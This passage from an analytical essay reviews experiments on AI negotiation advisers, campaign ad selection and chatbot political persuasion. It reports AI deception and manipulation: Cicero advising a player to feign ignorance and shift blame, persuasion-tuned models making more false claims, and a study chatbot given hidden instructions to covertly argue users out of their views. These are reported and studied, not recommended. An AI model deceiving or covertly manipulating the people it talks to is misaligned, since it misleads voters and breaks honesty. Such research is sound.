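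The completed trades make this explanation look incomplete. The table shows how many trades were completed in each kind of game and the two traders' average combined gain.

| Help available | Trades proposed with AI | Average joint gain | Trades proposed by hand | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 158 | 3.20 | 157 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 157 | 2.90 | 200 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 160 | 3.29 | 186 | 3.11 |

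Trades that began as the adviser's suggestions were almost as good and as numerous as the delegate's, even though players edited nearly 30% of the suggestions. Nearly 90% of the difference in total gains between the delegate games and the adviser games came from trades that players proposed by hand. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's offers may have encouraged everyone else to trade better. But they acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play by hand rather than give up control, which would also make the trades proposed by hand look better.

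The experiment is therefore good evidence that people like to keep control and leave about half the available advice unused, but much weaker evidence that advice loses value when a person acts on it. Trades that began with the adviser still created about 20 percent more gain than trades people made by hand in the same games. The AI also had only a small advantage over people to begin with. Groups of only AI agents achieved 59.5 percent of the possible gain, less than the 62.1 percent implied for people with delegates, which suggests that the delegate groups were partly lucky.

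Time pressure caused some of the loss. The AI took about 10.5 seconds to answer and players had 60 seconds to propose a trade, so those with an adviser or coach had less time to read the answer and decide. The delegate acted without a player having to read its advice first. A party leader with a whole evening to read would not have this problem, but she would if a rival surprised her during a meeting.

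These results don't show whether advice helps someone outmaneuver a rival, because everyone in a game had the same help and the AI mainly increased the group's total gain. In the delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer earned slightly more than those who did (21.8 compared with 20.1 percent of the possible group gain). That difference may again reflect which players chose to make their own offers, but it gives little sign that AI users were exploiting the others.

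Ignoring some of the advice could do more harm in politics than it did in the chip game. Each trade in the game changed which trades were possible later, but the AI could make a new suggestion every turn, so a player who ignored one could still use the next. In the opening example, the plan for the 20-seat party had three parts that depended on one another: whom to meet first, what to offer and when to vote. If the leader follows each recommendation 70 percent of the time, and her choices are independent, she carries out the whole plan only 34 percent of the time. A sensible adviser would give her a plan that still works when she skips a step, even if another plan would achieve more when followed in full.

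More trust in the AI would also help. Players who trusted AI more before the game used it more, and players were deliberately not told in the instructions that the AI outperformed people. A leader who had watched the AI's advice succeed for a year would probably follow more of it.

### Cicero as an adviser

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested advice in Diplomacy, a game where plans and alliances matter. The researchers turned Cicero, an AI program that plays Diplomacy, into an adviser that suggested moves and messages but left the playing to the human player. Each turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, and it revised the suggestions whenever the player sent a message. The study covered 12 games and 41 players, including veterans and complete beginners.

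The beginners accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves and 6.3 percent of the suggested messages. The veterans accepted 6.4 percent of the moves and 3.4 percent of the messages. These rates understate the influence of the advice, because players often reworded suggested messages or followed only some of the suggested orders for a turn.

Gu and colleagues estimated how each kind of advice was related to the number of supply centers a player gained or lost that turn. Players did best with both kinds. Advice on moves alone was associated with a slight gain, and advice on messages alone with worse results. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centers a turn, or one center every 20 turns. The effect is small, and the study was so small that a few strong players or unlucky alliances could have produced it.

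The beginners' results are more striking. In a typical game, three or four of the seven powers are eliminated, and beginners tend to go out early. Five games included beginners who received both kinds of advice, and only one of those beginners was eliminated. In the other four games, the beginners finished with more centers than they started with. Advice may therefore do more to help weak players catch up with their rivals than to help strong players outperform theirs by a wide margin, and the claim about superhuman advice depends on the second effect.

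The poor results for messages fit what is known about Cicero, which persuaded people only about half as often as people persuaded one another. A client who copies such an adviser's words gets its weakness at persuasion along with its strengths. Cicero dates from 2022 and today's models write far better, so they may no longer have this weakness.

Two of the failures had more to do with knowledge than with style. In one game, the player running Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, the adviser suggested feigning ignorance and shifting the blame. The player instead asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and held the city. Players also could not tell the adviser their broader aims, so it sometimes recommended attacking a power they were trying to ally with. They could explain those aims to a modern chatbot, but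 a politician may not want to put in writing which colleagues she intends to abandon.

### When only one side has help

The largest reported effects come from an experiment in which 120 senior executives negotiated a simulated business deal. Yadvinder Rana, who ran it, describes the results in *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, a podcast episode from AI meets Negotiation Expertise. When only the buyer had ChatGPT, the buyer did 48.2 percent better than the seller, and when only the seller had it, the seller did 40.6 percent better. When both had it, their joint gains were 84.4 percent higher than those of pairs without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2 percent.

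If these figures compare gains over each side's outside option, an assisted buyer took about 60 percent of the surplus and an assisted seller about 58 percent. Both shares are close to the 60.3 percent that GPT-5 took when it negotiated against business students itself. On this evidence, an AI that only advises can be about as useful as one that negotiates.

The executives used ChatGPT much as the party leader would. They had two and a half hours of training in how to question it, then an hour to work out the other side's interests, rehearse the conversation and collect answers to likely objections. The talks lasted 35 minutes, and the executives could consult ChatGPT only once, during a three-minute break. The advantage therefore came almost entirely from preparation, so slow advice may lose less of its value than the chip game suggests.

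The direction of the study's main result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The 120 executives made 60 pairs, and if Rana divided those evenly among the four arrangements (no help, buyer only, seller only and both), each had only 15 pairs. If the unassisted executives did not get comparable training, some of the advantage came from the training. Rana has called the research "still going on", and he earns money by advising companies on AI and negotiation. Accounts of how the help worked also conflict. According to the study's abstract, information sharing rose by 28.7 percent when both sides had ChatGPT, but Rana said in the interview that they shared less.

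### Coaching before and during the talks

Other trials tested whether AI can coach people to negotiate better. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues built a coach from transcripts of MBA students' negotiations. It bargained with users, identified their mistakes and explained them. Harvard's Program on Negotiation reports that users improved significantly more between two negotiations with this feedback than with no feedback or another kind. A client who learns a skill this way can use it in a negotiation without consulting anyone.

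A book can give some of the same help as an AI adviser. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) had 267 people prepare for a difficult conversation with a boss using either ChatGPT, a purpose-built AI coach called Trucey, or a handbook. The handbook's readers found it easier to use and felt more empowered than the users of either AI. In interviews, people said the AI's advice was wordy and came in fragments, whereas they could look through the handbook at their own pace.

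Trucey reduced fear the most, probably because it played the boss while people rehearsed, but its advantage over ChatGPT was small (about 0.23 standard deviations). The study measured how ready people felt, not what they later obtained. Fear still matters for premise 2, because a frightened client may abandon good advice at the first objection.

AI advice given during a negotiation is still largely untested. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes an experiment by Harang Ju of MIT in which an AI suggests messages while people negotiate, with some versions prompted to be warm and others to be dominant. The description doesn't include results.

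Deng (2026) registered a larger trial, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that could show more clearly what a human loses or adds. In it, 100 buyers contact 2,000 real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. The contacts are split equally among four conditions: no AI, AI information only, AI information with AI-written messages that buyers may edit, and AI information with AI-written messages that they must send unchanged. Comparing the discounts in the last two groups would show whether buyers' edits weaken the messages or improve them by drawing on something the AI does not know. The registration, from February 2026, contains no results.

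### What a human face is worth

Having the leader negotiate for herself also helps, because she avoids the penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found for players labeled AI. In their experiment, players labeled human who faced one opponent labeled human and one labeled AI made 62.9 percent of their two-player deals with the one labeled human. A leader might still face the penalty if her rivals know that she uses an AI.

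Bahmani (2026), in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, tested something close to this in two experiments. Some negotiators learned that their opponent had used AI for training or assistance, and others did not. In the first experiment, pairs of people negotiated in a laboratory. In the second, a larger online group negotiated against AI programs they believed were people.

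Knowing about the opponent's AI had no clear overall effect on results. Women tended to do worse when they knew, while men's results stayed about the same or rose slightly. Bahmani had expected women to feel threatened by stereotypes about their ability and men to feel that their masculinity was at stake, but the data supported neither explanation. The difference between men and women therefore needs to be confirmed before anyone builds a theory on it.

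These results suggest that an adviser the other side knows about hurts its client much less than an AI label does. But Bahmani studied talks between two sides, where neither could deal with anyone else. In coalition talks, a party that distrusts an AI-advised leader can join someone else, and nobody has tested how often that would happen. In the chip game, the screen never showed whether an offer came from a person or an AI, and Zhu and colleagues warn that people might trade more defensively if they knew.

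The leader also knows things that no transcript contains, such as who owes her a favor or which colleague agrees to everything in a meeting and regrets it afterwards. When she changes the advice for such a reason, she may improve it. Zhu and colleagues defend their players in a similar way. The cautious, even-handed trades that people preferred wasted some chips, but in a longer relationship they might have built trust that a nine-turn game could not reward.

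### When both sides have advisers

Rivals can buy advice too, and the executive study suggests that this changes the advantage a great deal. Suppose two unassisted sides would create a surplus of 30 million and take 15 million each. If help for one side left the total unchanged, an assisted buyer's share of 60 percent would be worth 18 million. If both sides had help and the total rose by 84.4 percent, each would get about 27.7 million. A company that only wants a good deal would therefore do better if its supplier also had an adviser, though a politician who wants to beat a rival would still be better off if the rival had none.

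The two sides may not need separate advisers. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. For some pairs, after they reached a deal, an AI interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. Both accepted 87 percent of the time. The AI was GPT-4.1, which was already nine months old when the experiment ran in January 2026.

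People were willing to confide in the AI because they did so after agreeing on a price. A buyer who urgently needs the domain hides her deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it against her. Once the price is fixed, she can safely reveal it, and the seller can admit that he would like a quick sale too. The revised deals rarely changed the price, but they added other terms that people had almost never thought to include. Participants with access to the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

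The same method could help coalition partners improve a program they have already signed. It would do little for a leader who wants a larger share at the other partners' expense, because it leaves the original division unchanged. Yang and Nyarko also told participants that they were not competing with each other for their bonus, a condition that rarely holds between party leaders.

People with equal access to AI may not get equal help from it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) points out that AI agents differ greatly in negotiating skill, so a party with a better model could keep some of its lead. Even with the same AI adviser, if one leader follows its advice twice as often as another, the advantage may go to the one who takes advice better, as it did among leaders with human advisers.

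In the parliament of 100 seats, if everyone had advice, the 20-seat leader would lose some of her advantages and keep others. The leader of the 10-seat party would learn to hide his fear of an election. The 25-seat party would learn that it can also form a majority with the largest party alone, and would demand more. But once the 20-seat leader has an agreement with the 25-seat party, the two smallest parties still have to compete for the last place in the coalition, however good their advisers are.

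## What better campaign decisions add to the vote

The leader of the 20-seat party has to bargain so carefully because her party won so few seats. With ten more, she would lead one of the two largest parties. An adviser might therefore help her more before the election than after it.

A campaign decides what to say, which voters to contact, and where and when to spend its money. The party chooses its policies and candidates, although a politician with a long record cannot credibly adopt just any position. Neither the campaign nor the party can do much about the state of the economy, most voters' loyalty to a party, or a rival's advantage from already holding the seat. Better advice can therefore win only votes that these factors don't decide.

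### Visits, calls and letters

A campaign can measure the effect of its visits, calls and letters by choosing at random which voters receive them, then comparing those voters' choices with everyone else's. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own, run in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, which canvasses door to door. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence for it.

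The opposing campaigns didn't know which voters were in these experiments, so they couldn't respond to them in particular. The results therefore cannot be explained by the two sides cancelling each other out, which is how political scientists have often explained weak campaign effects. Kalla and Broockman think extra contact achieves little because voters have already heard all the arguments they care to remember by the last weeks of the campaign. Most then follow the party label. Fewer Americans than before agree with one party on some issues and with the other party on the rest, so a clever message could persuade fewer people.

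Some of the exceptions suggest where good advice could help. Campaigns often persuaded voters many months before an election, but the effect faded before election day. They also persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. In general elections, persuasion occasionally worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who would object to them.

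Working America found such voters by running experiments on its messages early in the 2016 campaign. Some unexpected groups responded well, so it concentrated on them and stopped talking to people who reacted badly. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Kalla and Broockman estimated that this produced many thousands of additional votes, which would have cost many millions of dollars to win by other means. But the method finds persuadable groups only in some elections, and it requires a campaign large enough to run the experiments.

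The same article describes a much larger improvement in getting supporters to the polls. When Alan Gerber and Donald Green began testing turnout efforts in the late 1990s, they found that the usual phone calls and mailings had almost no effect. Campaigners later used psychology research to rewrite these messages, for example by adding gratitude or social pressure. Ordinary messages raise turnout by about 0.2 percentage points on average, and the rewritten ones raise it by about 2 points. A campaign that contacts 100,000 of its own supporters would therefore bring out about 2,000 extra voters instead of 200, at roughly the same cost.

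This is good evidence for premise 3, that skill can win large stakes, because a better idea seems to have multiplied the result by ten without more money. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the two averages come from different experiments. Green and Gerber have described the idea in a book, so rivals can copy it. An adviser that found the next such idea might give its client an advantage for an election or two.

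### Who can tell which message works?

Campaigns pay consultants well for their sense of what will persuade people. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested that sense by asking practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, as well as members of the public, to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The 1,524 practitioners did "barely better than chance" (The Democratic Strategist, *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*), and the 21,247 members of the public did just as well (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

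A better adviser would have plenty of room to improve on that if messages differ in their effects and someone can predict the differences. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examines both conditions using an archive from Swayable, a company that tests political ads. The archive covers 617 video ads that 51 campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Some people watched a campaign's ad, and others watched a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving. Everyone then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes every test of this kind that Swayable ran, so campaigns could not leave out the ads that failed.

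The average ad raised support by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidential level, and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues also estimated how much the ads' true effects varied, excluding the variation that comes from testing each ad on a limited number of people. The standard deviations were 1.4 points for 2018 (as later corrected), 0.5 for the lower 2020 races, and 0.3 for the presidential race. Some ads are therefore much better than others, though the differences are small in absolute terms.

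It was very hard to predict which ads would work better. Research assistants labeled each ad's tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that academics or consultants consider important. Features associated with success in one set of races were usually not associated with it in the next. Pushier ads made candidates better liked in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably win more votes. The main features together explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the races, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

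An adviser that had only studied past elections might therefore do little better than a consultant. One that learned during the campaign would have a better chance, because Hewitt and colleagues found in other data that policy ads which did well in one test tended to do well again six months later. An AI might also notice patterns in the ads that the research assistants' labels missed.

There is some evidence that language models predict persuasion better than practitioners do. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real average effects, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 did similarly well on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, and it matched or beat human forecasters. It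 is more than three and a half years old, so current models may well do better.

But GPT-4's predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments, and with differences in how groups such as men and women responded. A campaign needs to know those differences when it chooses whom to target. The high overall correlation was also measured across experiments on many different subjects, whose effects are probably easier to tell apart than those of 20 ads for the same candidate.

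Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) got a better result in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. Their system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from economics research with 78 percent accuracy. It was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which come up in most election campaigns. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) covers models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but its questions also come from economics papers, not campaign ads.

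AI has less trouble writing messages. In an experiment with 4,955 people, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that political messages by GPT-4 rivaled those by professional consultants. A campaign can now produce hundreds of competent drafts in a morning, which makes choosing well among them more valuable.

### The value of choosing the best ad

Suppose a campaign has 20 possible ads and an adviser that always picks the best. If the ads' true effects follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Based on the unrounded figures, the best ad in the 2020 races below the presidential level would have an effect of 1.18 + 1.87 × 0.47 = 2.06 points, compared with 1.18 for an average ad. In the presidential race, it would have an effect of 0.85 + 1.87 × 0.34 = 1.49 points, compared with 0.85. The best ad would be about 1.75 times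 as effective as an average one in both cases, and about 2.2 times as effective in the 2018 races, where ads varied more.

These multipliers are uncertain. For the presidential race, the 95 percent range for the standard deviation is 0.14 to 0.50 points, which would give a multiplier between 1.3 and 2.1 if the average effect stayed the same. For the other 2020 races, the range starts at zero, and if the standard deviation were zero, there would be nothing to gain by choosing.

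A real adviser would also make mistakes. If its predictions correlated with the ads' true effects at r, the ad it ranked highest would be on average 1.87 × r standard deviations better than a typical ad. With r = 0.3, the multiplier for the 2020 races falls from 1.75 to about 1.22, compared with 1 for a consultant who guesses at random.

A campaign can gain the same advantage by spending more. Hewitt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 for each vote it adds to a candidate's margin. At that price, $1 million spent on average ads adds 5,000 votes, and the same sum spent on the best of 20 ads adds about 8,750. A rival with average ads would need $1.75 million to add 8,750 votes if votes rise in proportion to spending, and might need somewhat more because the last dollars probably buy fewer votes than the first. Many candidates face opponents with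 twice their budget, and for them always picking the best of 20 ads would not close the gap.

Ads have far smaller effects in real elections than in surveys. People in a survey watch the whole ad and answer right away, while voters see it among many other things and have time to forget it. For the 2020 races below the presidential level, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects in surveys were about 100 times as large as in real elections. An ad that moved support by 1.51 points in a survey, on a simple for-or-against measure, would therefore move real votes by about 0.015 points. Choosing the best of 20 ads would raise that to about 0.026 points.

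This calculation assumes that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion, and Hewitt and colleagues knew of no test of that assumption. If the ad that does best in a survey is also the one people forget fastest, an adviser that learned from surveys would keep choosing the wrong ad. All the ads in the archive supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, so the figures may differ for other parties and countries.

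Campaigns can test their ads instead of relying on judgment, but testing helps campaigns with more money more. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that each ad costs $15,000 to produce and each test viewer costs $2.50. In their simulations, a campaign with $5 million gained 15,197 votes by testing its ads, while one with $1 million gained 1,581. They concluded that experiments increase the influence of money in elections, because a campaign needs money both to find the best ad and to show it to millions of people.

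An adviser that could pick the best of 20 scripts before anyone filmed them would avoid most of the cost of testing. The simulations assume that ads' effects vary by about half the average effect, slightly more than in the 2020 figures for vote choice. On that assumption, perfect selection would nearly double the votes each campaign gains from advertising. The smaller campaign would go from 5,000 votes to about 9,800, a much bigger gain than it could get from testing. But the larger one would go from 25,000 to about 49,000, so its lead would also nearly double.

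### Close races and bigger decisions

A defender of the claim could reply that small margins often decide elections. Suppose a party spends $1 million on ads in each of 50 districts, with 300,000 voters in each. Without the adviser, its results would be spread evenly between losing by 10 points and winning by 10. If the adviser chooses the best ads, the party's margin improves by 3,750 votes, or 1.25 points, in every district. The party then wins the districts it would have lost by less than 1.25 points, about three of the 50.

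Three seats could easily decide who governs in a parliament of 100. The party leader with 55 votes can lose only four of them and keep her majority. But the party in this example needs $50 million for the adviser to win it those three seats, and it may lose them at the next election if its rivals have found an equally good adviser by then.

Large gains may also be easier to find outside advertising. Kalla and Broockman stress that their experiments did not measure the effects of a candidate's qualities, positions or overall message, and they think a candidate who changed her positions might well change the result. Campaigns sometimes turned voters against candidates with unusually unpopular positions, so a party might gain more by dropping such a position than by defending it with better ads. Voters everywhere would hear about the change through ordinary news coverage, without the party paying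 for airtime. An adviser could tell the leader which policy to drop, but she would still have to persuade her members to drop it and voters to believe her.

An ambitious person with little money may have a better opportunity in the primary, when a party chooses its candidate. In a district where 60 percent of people reliably vote for one party, the winner of that party's primary will almost certainly win the seat. Persuasion works better in primaries because voters can't choose between the candidates by party. Good advice could therefore matter a great deal in the primary but hardly at all in the general election. It would win the client a seat her party already held, so the party would gain nothing.

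Parties can also gain votes by making deals with each other. Suppose the largest party has 40 percent of the vote in a district where the candidate with the most votes wins, and two smaller parties have 32 and 20 percent. If the 20 percent party withdraws its candidate, the 32 percent party wins as long as more than 8 of those 20 points move to it and none go to the largest party. No realistic ad could move that many votes. The leader of the 32 percent party would have to offer something in return, perhaps by withdrawing her own candidate in another district, and an adviser with good local forecasts could tell her which districts to trade. As in other coalition bargaining, the largest party might make the 20 percent party a better offer.

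American evidence may also understate how much persuasion can achieve in a five-party system. A voter who would never switch from Democrat to Republican might switch quite easily between two left-wing parties. The field experiments cannot show how large that difference is, because they measured American elections, most of which have only two serious candidates.

### How campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms

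In the run-up to the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns used AI mostly for office work. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a survey of 68 campaign professionals, about as many Republicans as Democrats, in which 87 percent said they used AI at least several times a week. About 77 percent used it to produce more work, two thirds for research and following the news, 59 percent to draft text, and 53 percent to create ads. Only 23 percent used it to decide which voters to target, and a third had no policy on how to use it.

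The survey was a small online one by four newsletter authors and consultants, whose readers may be keener on AI than the average campaign worker. Even so, it suggests that few campaigns had handed strategy over to AI by the summer of 2026. Some used AI in ways that voters could see. Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026) noted in August that ads made entirely by AI were becoming more common, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described campaigns trying out AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

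The ad maker Trent Wisecup used AI more like the adviser in the party leader's story, as he explains in *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026). He trained Google's Gemini on 125 of his award-winning ads and now has it grade each new script, which he rewrites until it gets an A. Because AI models tend to give flattering feedback, he also has Anthropic's Claude grade the script. For important campaigns, he creates two imaginary voters, a man and a woman of the kind his candidate needs to win over, and tests his ideas on them. He used to write an acceptable script in about five minutes, and the new process has added many hours to his week.

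Wisecup says that these imaginary panels are as useful as the best focus groups he has attended. He may be right that the criticism improves his work, especially since he finds it easier to accept from a machine than from a colleague. But a model that has learned from his past winners will probably rate scripts highly when they resemble those winners, and Hewitt and colleagues found that what works in one election often fails in the next. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that asking many models cannot replace asking real people, and finds simulations most reliable when they draw on real answers from the same survey. A campaign could therefore test a few ads on real voters and have the AI use the results to judge the rest.

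Both parties already have this kind of help. In Greenwood's survey, 82 percent of the Democrats preferred Claude, 74 percent of the Republicans used ChatGPT most, and nearly three quarters of all respondents thought AI would be essential to compete within an election or two. If two opponents get equally good advice about their ads, the richer one benefits more. If average ads cost $200 a vote, a candidate who spends $1.5 million gains 2,500 more votes than one who spends $1 million. If AI makes both candidates' ads 1.75 times as effective, the difference grows to 4,375 votes.

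## What AI conversations do to voters' opinions

A chatbot can answer each voter's own objections for as long as the voter keeps typing, whereas an ad gives everyone the same message. Experiments with such chatbots are the best measure of how far well-chosen words can move voters. They are relevant to strategic advice, even though the chatbots talk to voters directly, because a candidate or canvasser can speak words that an AI has written. If even the chatbots win few votes, an AI adviser working through people probably won't win many more by argument alone.

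### Points on a scale and changed votes

Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, told the AI to be respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. On a scale from 0 (for Harris) to 100 (for Trump), the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

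A person can shift 3.9 points on this scale without changing their vote. Someone who goes from 90 to 86, for example, still prefers Trump by a wide margin. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Those who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, and 2.2 points less likely to choose Trump, than those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. In Canada and Poland, the corresponding differences were between 6 and 10 points.

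These figures overstate what a party would gain if it alone had a chatbot, because they compare people whom two chatbots pushed in opposite directions. Among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris AI, Harris's vote was 2.1 points higher after the conversation than before it. Among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI, Trump's was 1.4 points higher. Some of this may have come from existing supporters, who became more likely to say they would vote at all.

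Participants gave all these answers right after the conversation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, and that effects reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Ordinary campaign contact also works better on ballot measures.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

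*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject, covering more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than fixed 200-word messages written by the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52 percent more persuasive. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

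An AI-written speech delivered by a candidate is more like a fixed message than a conversation. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10.5 points on a 100-point scale in conversation and 6.9 points with a fixed message. On those figures, a speech would have about two thirds of the chatbot's effect if the audience listened as closely as people in a paid survey read.

The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions.

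| Change | Average gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be as persuasive as it can | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same selection with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

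Facts helped more than psychological techniques. Two methods that campaigners admire, framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", worked less well than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

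Much of the AI's strength seems to have come from producing a relevant fact for every objection within seconds. A human canvasser can't do that from memory, so some of the advantage would disappear if the AI only gave advice. Knowing about the listener added very little, so the AI's persuasion doesn't look much like Bostrom's "social manipulation", which depends on modeling people.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the AI models made some false claims despite instructions to stick to facts, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries. Nobody in these experiments argued back. If a party leader repeated the same claims in public, rivals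 and reporters would check them, and she would be blamed for the mistakes.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that, among newer models, the instruction to use information made Claude more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. In the same study, four models available in August 2025 raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

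*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage over campaign ads for models from a few months earlier. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short ads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI. The AI label that reduced players' earnings by 18 percent in group bargaining may therefore matter much less when the AI is offering arguments instead of competing for a share.

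### Changing minds and getting people to act

An opinion helps a campaign only if the person acts on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. Compared with conversations about a nonpolitical topic, conversations about the petition raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

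The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which could easily be chance. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. These correlations also don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

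Still, the results for particular strategies suggest that an effective way to change opinions may not be an effective way to win signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signatures by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. The strategy that raised signatures most, by 23.7 points, combined all the others. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but won signatures mainly from people who already did.

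For a campaign, this looks more like turnout work than persuasion. An adviser that learned only from opinion surveys might recommend the wrong script for getting supporters to the polls. But even the worst script in the second experiment had about two thirds the effect of the best, so a campaign would probably gain more by getting more supporters to listen than by perfecting the script. Signing a petition takes far less effort than voting, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

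### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Outside a survey, people talk to a chatbot about politics only if they choose to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot could change people's views during ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

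For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions were to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

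The researchers chose conditions that favored hidden persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about work or money. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks the subject had come up for only a third of the group whose chatbot had hidden instructions. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, the topic had still never come up for 40 percent of that group, and the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

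Hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

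This comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward. If that effect faded over a month as much as the effect of talking to GPT-4o did, it would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, which is still around four times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

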